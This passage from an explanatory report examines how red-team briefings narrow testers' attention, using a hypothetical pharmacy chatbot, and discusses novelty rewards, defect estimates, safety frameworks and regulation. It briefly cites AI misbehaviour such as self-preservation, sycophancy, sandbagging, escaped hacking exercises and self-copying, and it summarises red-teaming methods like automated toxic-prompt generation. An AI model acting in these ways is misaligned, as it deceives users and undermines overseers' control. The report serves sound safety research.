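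Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to check ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself, which agents without summaries almost never raised. The summaries didn't count towards the agents' writing limit, so they still had room to explore. They also had no instruction to narrow their search, so this looks very much like anchoring.

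The average fell only slightly because the summaries helped with some behaviours. Agents with summaries were better at spotting a model that deferred to users who were wrong, succeeding in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents without summaries. They were worse at spotting a model that withheld information from users who might harm animals, succeeding in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60.

### Giving testers different briefings

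A developer that can't predict which briefing will work better could use both. Suppose it can do two runs, which succeed independently at the rates above. The table shows the chance that at least one agent finds each behaviour.

| Pair of agents | Deferring to users | Withholding information about animals |
|---|---|---|
| Both without summaries | 46% | Over 99% |
| Both with summaries | 87% | 82% |
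| One of each | 74% | 97% |

The mixed pair has the best average, about 86%, but two agents with summaries average 85%. Mixing mainly helps the developer avoid a pair of agents without summaries, which averages 73%. Sheshadri and colleagues chose these two behaviours because the agents differed so much on them, so mixing would usually help less.

Giving testers different briefings helps less if the briefings all draw on the same list of risks. According to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a study of practitioners, people who reused existing datasets often took their idea of variety from the datasets' categories and overlooked risks outside them. Testers given one category each, or parameterised instructions, would have the same problem if all the categories or parameter values came from one taxonomy.

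It may work better to give each tester a different person to imitate, without naming a harm. One Marigold tester could play a customer who comes back every evening, another a carer buying medicine for somebody else, and another a teenager who has found a parent's phone.

Software can also add variety. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, the best tools used a second model to write many different prompts for the agent. They raised the agent's success rate from 35.5% to between 52% and 58%, while the same techniques without the second model didn't help. Most of the improvement was on models that were easier to audit, and it largely disappeared on the hardest ones.

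### Asking questions instead of listing harms

Testers who receive a list tend to check its entries. An open question may get them to think about customers instead. Marigold's briefing could replace "failure to recognise an emergency" with "Who will act on an answer without talking to anybody else?" The man with chest pain and the woman with the mole are both answers to that question.

General questions probably aren't enough. They were part of the document that didn't help the Google employees, and in the Waso survey a general question did worse than concrete situations. A useful question therefore needs to include a person and a situation.

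Telling people to be creative has mixed results. Feffer and colleagues cite psychological research in which this instruction helped people produce ideas, but how much it helped depended on the accompanying constraints. They also cite a trade-off between the amount of information people get and the variety of their output. Anthropic told its crowdworkers to be creative, and some of them still kept to one template.

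A question can also work like an entry on a list of harms if it names the harm and calls for a yes or no answer, such as "Does Marigold ever encourage disordered eating?"

### Paying for new kinds of failure

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, presented in 2011; journal version 2015) tested paying for surprises instead of paying the same amount for every finding. The study used two classifiers that detect hate speech or adult content on web pages so that advertisers can avoid those pages. Each classifier also gives a confidence score, and the researchers were looking for "unknown unknowns", pages that a classifier got wrong with high confidence.

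Random checks rarely uncover these errors. Fewer than one web page in 1,000 contains hate speech, so if a classifier is right 95% of the time, someone would have to inspect about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that it had labeled harmless.

Attenberg and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk to submit pages that would fool the classifiers. They paid workers 1 cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for a page that succeeded, with the most for errors that a classifier made most confidently. More than 25% of the pages submitted against the adult content classifier exposed an error. When reviewers checked a sample spread evenly across the confidence scores, they found errors in 16% of pages. For hate speech, the figures were 27% and 9%.

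A quarter of the errors workers found were pages the classifier had passed as harmless with 100% confidence. The two methods also found different kinds of error. A model trained on the workers' pages did poorly on the reviewers' pages, and vice versa.

This is good evidence that payment can steer people towards blind spots, but the workers still knew which harm to look for. The bonus depended on the classifier's confidence, so a page could earn the maximum even if the developers had already seen many similar pages.

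A chatbot's replies don't usually come with a confidence score, but testers could try to disprove what its developers believe about it. In *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, which builds on the earlier work, workers see a rule that roughly describes how a model makes its confident predictions, then look for cases that fit the rule but that the model gets wrong. Marigold's staff could similarly write down what they are sure of, such as "Marigold always sends people with chest pain to a doctor", and pay the most for a conversation that proves them wrong.

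A developer can also pay testers for novelty, for example $40 for the first report of a kind of failure and $5 for each repeat. Casper and colleagues found that a similar reward was essential when they trained a program to write prompts that made GPT-2, an older model, produce toxic text. With a bonus for prompts that differed from one another, the share of toxic output rose from under 1% to 31%. Without the bonus, the program wrote prompts consisting almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of them produced toxic text. People are unlikely to get stuck so badly, but testers paid for novelty are likely to argue that two nearly identical overdose examples count as different kinds of failure.

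### A place to report anything else

A category for "something else" is easy to add to a reporting form. Marigold's tester could have used it to report that the chatbot grew more flattering as the evening went on. But it probably does little to help anyone notice the flattery, because the students with shortened fault trees had a branch for "all other problems" and still put too few failures there.

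The order of the questions on the form may matter more. If testers describe the problem in their own words before they see any categories, staff can sort the descriptions later. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* describes one practitioner who fixed 22 categories before testing began and another who collected people's conversations with a model and then grouped them into six types of risk. Sorting afterwards takes longer and makes it harder to compare one engagement with the next, but the categories then come from the findings.

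### What wider testing costs

Wider testing produces many reports that nobody can use. In an early version of *Beat the Machine*, workers earned the same bonus for any error, and they found it easiest to submit harmless pages that the classifier wrongly flagged, while the researchers wanted hateful pages that it had missed. Other workers submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong about them. To get useful results, Attenberg and colleagues had to give workers more direction by splitting the task in two and tying the bonus to the size of the error.

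Unbriefed testers also rediscover problems the developer already knows about. The developer can reduce this waste by having its own staff check new reports against its list of known problems, though this takes some of their time.

Severity is the hardest thing to judge, because no standard covers a finding that breaks no rule. Even with written instructions, Casper and colleagues' contractors agreed on only 60.5% of statements, and for 11.7% one contractor said true and the other said false. Testers can help by writing down who would be hurt and how, but somebody at the company still has to decide whether Marigold's kindness to the woman with the mole is a defect.

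### How many hours to leave free

Suppose the pharmacy chain hires ten testers for a 40-hour week and has to divide the 400 hours between the harms on its list and everything else. Let w be the harm the chain would prevent if testers found every failure in an area and staff fixed them all. If each hour finds a fixed fraction r of whatever remains, then h hours in that area are worth, on average,

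w(1 − e^(−rh))

With r = 0.01, 100 hours capture about 63% of the value and 200 hours about 86%.

Now suppose that the listed harms are five times as severe, so that w is 10 for them and 2 for everything else, and that r is 0.01 in both areas. The chain should keep adding hours to the listed harms until one more hour there is worth the same as an hour elsewhere. Writing h₁ for the hours on listed harms and h₂ for the rest, that point comes when

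10e^(−0.01h₁) = 2e^(−0.01h₂)

The solution is to give the listed harms 100 × ln 5, or about 161, more hours than the rest. With 400 hours in total, that is about 280 for the listed harms and 120 for the rest.

| Assumption | Hours on listed harms | Hours on the rest | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No free testing | 400 | 0 | 9.8 |
| Unlisted failures equally easy to find (r = 0.01) | 280 | 120 | 10.8 |
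| Unlisted failures five times harder to find (r = 0.002) | 335 | 65 | 9.9 |

A chain with fewer than 161 hours should spend them all on the list, because an hour there is always worth more than an hour of free testing. Free testing is therefore worthwhile only when there are enough hours to exhaust the obvious subjects.

In the bottom row, 65 free hours add almost nothing, but anchoring may be part of the reason unlisted failures are hard to find. If a free morning before the briefing kept r at 0.01 instead of 0.002, the total could reach 10.8, which is more than anchored testers can reach however they divide their hours.

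All of this rests on guesses, and the least certain is the value of 2 for failures that nobody has thought of. If those failures mattered as much as the listed ones, an even split would be best. If they were worth less than about 0.2, they should get no time. The formula also assumes that testers stay in their area, but in practice people with free time drift back to familiar harms, and someone testing medicines may stumble on something new. It leaves out the staff time needed to read odd reports, which makes free hours look like a better use of time than they are.

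### Estimating how many kinds of failure remain

A team can use the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published and credited to Alan Turing, to judge from the chain's findings how likely the next one is to be new. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) explains it with the example of a zoologist who records animals on an island one at a time. The chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is roughly the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of animals seen so far.

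For a red team, the species correspond to kinds of failure and the animals to findings. If Marigold's testers file 120 findings and nine kinds of failure appear only once, the estimated chance that the next finding will be of a new kind is 9 ÷ 120, or 7.5%, which is about one in 13.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose using the same ratio to decide when software is ready for release. They show that on average it overstates the true chance of a user encountering an undiscovered defect, which is the safer direction, but it can be too low in a particular case. In their simulation of 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the ratio averaged 29.3% against a true 27.7%, but it was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples.

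They also explain that the estimate's meaning depends on who does the sampling. If the reports come from users, it applies to what the next user might encounter. If they come from a program that feeds random inputs to the software, it applies to what that program might hit next. With a briefed red team, it is the chance that the same people, working from the same briefing, will find something new. If the whole team spent the week on medicines, the estimate could fall to 1% without anybody having tested a conversation with a lonely customer. A low estimate may therefore mean only that the testers have found most of what the briefing would lead them to.

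Paying for novelty distorts the estimate in the opposite direction. If testers stop reporting repeats, nearly every kind of failure will appear only once in the reports, and the estimate will climb towards 100%. The chain would have to ask for repeats too, even if it pays little for them. It also has to decide what counts as a separate kind of failure, because splitting one kind into several can create more kinds that appear only once.

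The estimate is more useful when calculated separately for directed and free hours. Suppose the 280 directed hours produced 100 findings, with four kinds seen once, and the 120 free hours produced 20 findings, with five kinds seen once. The estimates are 4% for directed hours and 25% for free hours. At those rates, the team can expect a new kind of failure about every 70 directed hours and every 24 free hours. This favours more free testing if all new failures matter equally, but if each new listed failure matters five times as much, the directed hours are worth more.

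### What developers have committed to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, December 2025) scores the frameworks in which 12 companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. One of its 65 criteria is open-ended red teaming by third parties. To score highly, a company must commit to having outsiders look for unknown risks before release, and give details of their time, access, resources and expertise.

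Eleven of the 12 companies scored 0%. Amazon scored 10%, the mark for barely mentioning a subject. The companies scored little better on open-ended testing by their own staff, where Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA got 10% and the rest got 0%.

These scores measure only what the companies promised in their frameworks, not what they did. OpenAI gave GPT-4o's outside testers open-ended instructions in 2024, and Anthropic published its crowdworker study in 2022, but neither company earned credit for this because its framework didn't commit it to repeating the work. The frameworks may also have changed since they were scored, as Anthropic's did in February 2026.

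This kind of commitment is possible, since OpenAI once made a similar one. Stelling and colleagues point out that the early "beta" version of its framework included a workstream for identifying new categories of risk and described the existing categories as "almost certainly not exhaustive". The later version they assessed scored 0% for open-ended testing, both by staff and by outsiders.

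## How briefing content is chosen and revised between engagements

Without a commitment to look for new categories of risk, a new kind of harm gets into the next briefing only if somebody at the company puts it there. OpenAI's staff write the first list of subjects for an engagement. Ahmad and colleagues name four things they can draw on:

- early evaluations of the model, especially where staff expect it to have improved;
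- subjects that have caused trouble under the company's content policies before;
- the wider context, which might include an approaching election;
- the uses that the company expects people to find for the model.

An internal red team may try the model first and suggest where outside testers should concentrate. According to OpenAI (2023), outside experts have also helped the company develop risk taxonomies for their fields.

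Priority risks differ a good deal between products. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and whether the model could act on its own or seek power. For its image generator DALL-E 3, it gave more weight to misleading pictures and biased portrayals of people. The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* adds that OpenAI chose GPT-4's subjects partly from risks it had seen in earlier AI systems and partly from fields that users were becoming more interested in.

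The company already has most of this information, but its records may have gaps. Suppose the pharmacy chain had an older chatbot that deleted each conversation when the customer closed it. Staff planning the tests of Marigold could learn from the old complaints that customers received wrong doses, but not that some customers came back every night with the same worry.

Evaluations can change a developer's priorities within days, but only for harms that someone knows how to measure. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced that a few days of internal evaluations of Astra, a model it had not yet released, had shown large advances in hacking. Based on these results and expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, a level of danger in its safety framework.

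### Frameworks, laws and standards

Some briefing subjects come from developers' own safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers severe risks from new capabilities, tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. It puts less understood dangers, such as a model that deliberately underperforms in tests, in a separate group for research. Fortune (2025) reported that this version of the framework split safety experts, although several praised its clearer categories.

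These criteria suit a framework for catastrophes, but they would be a poor way to choose the content of a whole briefing. A chatbot that gradually causes a woman to lose sleep does harm that is neither immediate nor irreversible. Requiring risks to be measurable also favours subjects that researchers have already studied. Cohere, another AI developer, left radiological and nuclear risks out of its framework, along with AI that acts or copies itself without permission, because it considered the research on their likelihood too immature. Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the 12 companies they reviewed monitored only two to four areas of risk, and that most, unlike Cohere, did not explain their choice.

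Laws now influence these lists too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a Californian law on advanced models. The framework covers four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. Manipulation was not one of the three areas OpenAI tracked in 2025.

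Manipulation's new place on the list doesn't mean that testers will look for it. OpenAI writes that its approach to manipulation is at an early stage, and that monitoring after release may deal with the risk better than evaluations beforehand. This is reasonable for an influence campaign, because each post may look innocent and only the pattern across posts reveals the campaign, but monitoring finds a campaign only after it has begun.

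The EU code has been final since July 2025 (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025), and its safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. Developers that sign must give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand information and access to models, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Enforcement starts in 2027 for models that were already on the market.

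According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the European Commission wants these developers to address cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. OpenAI's four categories don't include fundamental rights. Xinhua's summary may simplify the rules, but a developer that briefs testers from its own framework could easily miss this difference.

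The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code also requires a developer to assign four duties: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. A developer could divide the work on a briefing the same way. The manager who owns a risk would draft the list of priority risks, and somebody with an assurance role, who gains nothing from a smooth launch, would ask what the list left out.

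The nearest equivalent in the United States is voluntary and broader. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, July 2024) is a profile of generative AI written for NIST. Its 12 risks, listed in *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* (2026), include false information, privacy, environmental damage and "human-AI configuration". An unhealthy attachment to a chatbot might belong under that last heading, but few testers would guess so from the name.

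According to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, NIST is revising the main framework, which dates from January 2023. NIST (2026) also published a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI agents in November, with comments open until 18 December. NIST now calls AI "super intelligence", so the draft's title may confuse people looking for it. A team that copies headings from any of these documents should record the version, because the next version may have different gaps.

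### From a finding to the next briefing

Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI turns testers' reports into policies and automated tests. Marigold's reply to the man with chest pain shows how these steps might work.

1. A tester reports that Marigold recommended an antacid to a man who may be having a heart attack.
2. Staff compare the reply with the policy and find no rule about emergencies. They write one, which requires Marigold to tell anyone with possible signs of a heart attack to call an ambulance.
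3. A language model takes the tester's prompt and writes several hundred variations, with other symptoms and other ways of describing them.
4. A classifier checks whether Marigold's replies follow the new rule.
5. Engineers change Marigold, and staff rerun the test on this version and every later one.
6. When staff plan the next engagement, they look at the scores and decide how much human testing emergencies still need.

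OpenAI followed much the same steps for DALL-E 3. Open-ended testing had exposed weaknesses involving misleading, sexually explicit and self-harm images. OpenAI based automated tests on the testers' prompts and used GPT-4 to write more prompts like them. In DALL-E 3, a language model rewrites each user's request before it reaches the image generator. A classifier built on GPT-4 checked whether this language model either refused a forbidden request or changed it enough to comply with the policy.

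OpenAI built these tests only for selected parts of the problem areas. That saves work, but staff see scores only for the findings they turned into tests, so they can more easily forget the others when planning the next round.

OpenAI began recruiting experts for the early GPT-4 rounds in August 2022 with a first guess about which areas were riskiest. It adjusted the areas after testing and repeated the process as it added protections. The discovery that GPT-4 could encrypt text, for example, led directly to new evaluations.

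### Emotional reliance becomes a standard test

OpenAI's 2024 list of questions for testers asked whether a model had become more willing to form emotional attachments, but emotional reliance did not become a standard test for almost another year. During that time, the company released and withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it was still working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that its systems had sometimes not behaved as intended in sensitive situations, and identified long conversations as an area for improvement.

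On 27 October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* announced that emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide would join the baseline safety tests for future models. The company had mapped the types of harm and measured them using evaluations, real conversations and user research. It then reviewed its definitions with outside experts, changed the model and measured again. Its account doesn't mention red teaming.

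Real conversations were probably important because the problem is rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, so somebody who read 1,000 messages at random would have about a 74% chance of seeing none. But OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, showed such signs.

OpenAI also explained some of its priorities. Among severe mental health problems, it started with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms, and because its existing work on suicide already dealt with the most acute form of depression. Publishing reasons along with the list of categories lets outside experts challenge the choices.

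The new category is useful, but two testers could reasonably disagree about whether it covers the woman with the mole. OpenAI's example of unhealthy reliance is an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. The woman is losing sleep, which affects her well-being, but she is attached to reassurance more than to Marigold and hasn't given up any relationships for it.

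In the addendum, OpenAI reports that scores on the new emotional reliance test rose from 50.7% for the August version of GPT-5 to 97.6% for the October version. The test checks whether replies break OpenAI's own policies, so a flaw in those policies would not lower the score. The clinicians who judged replies for the company agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also says it designs such tests to be hard enough that models don't score near 100%, so this one soon needed harder questions.

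### How a list repeats its own omissions

Suppose ten testers each work a 40-hour week following Marigold's briefing. They spend 240 hours on medicines and 160 on the other three listed harms. Every ten hours of testing produce three findings about medicines or two about anything else on the list, so the chain receives 72 findings about medicines and 32 about the rest. If it then divides the next engagement's hours in proportion to the findings, medicines get 72 ÷ 104, or 69%. If nothing else changes, the ratio of medicine hours to other hours grows by half with each engagement.

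| Engagement | Hours on medicines | Hours on the other listed harms | Hours on unlisted harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Second | 69% | 31% | 0% |
| Third | 77% | 23% | 0% |
| Fourth | 84% | 16% | 0% |

By the fourth engagement, medicines look like an overwhelming problem, although testers find failures there only one and a half times as fast as elsewhere. The last column stays at zero however dangerous the unlisted harms are, because testers get no hours to look for them and so report no findings that would justify hours in the next engagement.

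A real developer would use more judgement than this and would also fix what testers found. Fixes would make medicine failures harder to find, which would slow or reverse the drift towards medicines. But the freed hours would go to the other listed harms, and the zeros would remain until somebody used information from outside the findings.

Microsoft's testing of its Bing chatbot shows that a list from an earlier round needn't stop a team from finding new risks. The second round worked from the risks found in the first but still turned up a series of new ones, and the team changed its priorities to investigate them. It isn't clear how much the testers' freedom contributed, because the second round also involved more people and tested a different target, a finished application that combined GPT-4 with Microsoft's own protections.

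The opposite problem can also occur, when findings never reach the people who draw up the threat models. Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 companies at 10% or less on committing to use red-teaming findings in their threat models. Some companies may do this without promising to, but if they don't, a tester can discover a new route to harm and the next briefing will still describe the old one.

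### Letting new subjects in

Reports from the outside world are the most obvious way to correct a briefing, since users aren't limited to the subjects it covers. OpenAI's governance framework lists several ways the company may learn of a possible incident, including automated monitoring, employees, support tickets, regulators and the press. OpenAI then investigates the cause and may hold a retrospective. The framework doesn't mention adding the lessons to testers' instructions, which would take little extra work.

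Companies could learn from one another's incidents too. Anthropic searched its own transcripts for escaped hacking exercises only after OpenAI disclosed something similar. A formal system for sharing such information is still some way off. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 400 people, lists incident information sharing as an area for future work.

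Complaints won't reveal the woman with the mole, but the chain could find her by counting something not defined as a harm, such as customers who ask nearly the same question on more than ten nights in a month. Many of these customers will be fine, and some may just be asking when the pharmacy opens, so staff would have to read a sample, with proper protection for customers' privacy, to learn whether the pattern is a new subject for testers.

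A developer can free testers' time for new subjects by moving old ones to automated tests. Ahmad and colleagues say the choice between human testing and established evaluations depends on how mature those evaluations are. If three versions of Marigold in a row pass the automated heart attack test, the chain could reduce human testing of heart attacks to a small check, in which one tester tries to write an emergency that the automated test misses. If she succeeds, the subject goes back into the briefing. It should also go back after a big change to the product, such as a voice feature, because the old test contains only typed messages. Some of the saved hours should go to open-ended testing, or they will all go back to the subjects on the briefing's list.

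Logging effort as well as findings corrects the comparison between listed harms. In the example above, the chain would see three findings per ten hours for medicines and two for the rest, a much smaller difference than the raw counts of 72 and 32. The log also separates harms that testers spent 40 hours on without finding anything, which is mild evidence of safety, from harms they never tested, where the lack of findings is no evidence.

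Testers can also change the briefing. OpenAI invites them to help shape its sample questions, and it told applicants to its Red Teaming Network that it would emphasise new perspectives in later rounds. New testers help because they haven't worked from the previous list, though they lose some of that advantage if the developer gives it to them at the start.

A written record of proposed amendments would show whether the invitation to propose them has any effect. OpenAI's governance framework has a comparable rule under which senior staff and certain internal groups may propose changes, and the company publishes material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. The rule doesn't list outside testers among those who may propose changes, though OpenAI may consult outside experts. A developer could keep a similar log for its briefings, including rejected proposals. If three unconnected testers ask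 for the same subject in three engagements and staff decline each time, a senior employee should read the reasons for refusing.

The 2024 review by Feffer and colleagues ends with a set of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after red teaming. Several of them work well for checking a list carried over from the last engagement. The answers below are invented for Marigold.

| Question | An answer that repeats the old list | An answer that somebody can check |
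|---|---|---|
| How did the organisers identify this vulnerability? | It was in the last briefing. | Pharmacists reported 14 customers who had taken paracetamol twice. |
| Why did they put it ahead of others? | It produced the most findings. | It produced three findings per ten hours, and an overdose can destroy the liver. |
| How much risk is acceptable? | As little as possible. | At most one unsafe recommendation in 10,000 conversations about medicines. |
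| What blind spots might the team have? | None that we know of. | All ten testers write fluent English, and none has an anxiety disorder. |
| What resources did the testing use? | 400 hours. | 240 hours on medicines, 160 on other listed harms, none on customers who keep returning. |

The question about priorities is the most useful and the easiest to dodge, because a developer can defend any single item on its list by explaining why the harm is serious. A proper answer names something the developer left out and explains why it mattered less. The pharmacy chain can do this only for subjects it has considered, so the question about blind spots belongs with the one about priorities.

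### Who decides what counts as harm

All these corrections leave the final decision with the developer. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a report by researchers from Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, questions that arrangement. The researchers interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events, where people could only test systems that companies had already built. They ask what counts as problematic behaviour by a model, who gets to define it, and whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". They want the public to have a say during development, starting from people's everyday experience of harm.

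For Marigold, this might mean inviting pharmacists, carers and people with health anxiety to help write the first briefing. Someone who has spent a year checking the same mole would probably add the missing harm in a few minutes, while the developer's staff might never think of it, even if they are skilled and well-meaning.

Involving the public wouldn't remove the problem of anchoring, since testers would still be working from a list. The public's list could include risks recently in the news and leave out a danger that only a chemist would recognise. People would also disagree, probably more than OpenAI's clinicians did. The stronger reason to include the public is that they bear much of the harm.

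Developers can reply that much of this work has to stay confidential. Ahmad and colleagues warn that exposing a little-known jailbreak could help people misuse a model, and that testers who see a model early could gain an unfair advantage in research or business. Work for the Red Teaming Network may stay confidential indefinitely. Feffer and colleagues reviewed six exercises in 2024, and organisers had published examples of harmful behaviour in only three. Some of the other organisers withheld examples as "too sensitive".

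The risk of misuse strongly justifies withholding working attacks and details of weapons, but it is a much weaker argument for withholding a briefing's headings and the reasons behind them. The heading "emotional reliance" would not help anyone cause harm, and OpenAI published its definition, its estimates and some of its reasoning without apparent danger. However, revealing that a developer had skipped a particular kind of weapon could show an attacker where to try first. A developer could give that part of the list to a government institute and publish the rest.

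Confidentiality also makes it harder for outsiders to learn what a briefing left out. A tester who proposed a subject that the company rejected may be unable to say so publicly. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that developers might disclose the categories they tested, the testers' backgrounds, and examples that influenced decisions, but they don't suggest disclosing the categories that developers considered and dropped. They accept that companies need to do more to bring public views into decisions about how models should behave, and that red teaming needs risk thresholds set by outsiders.
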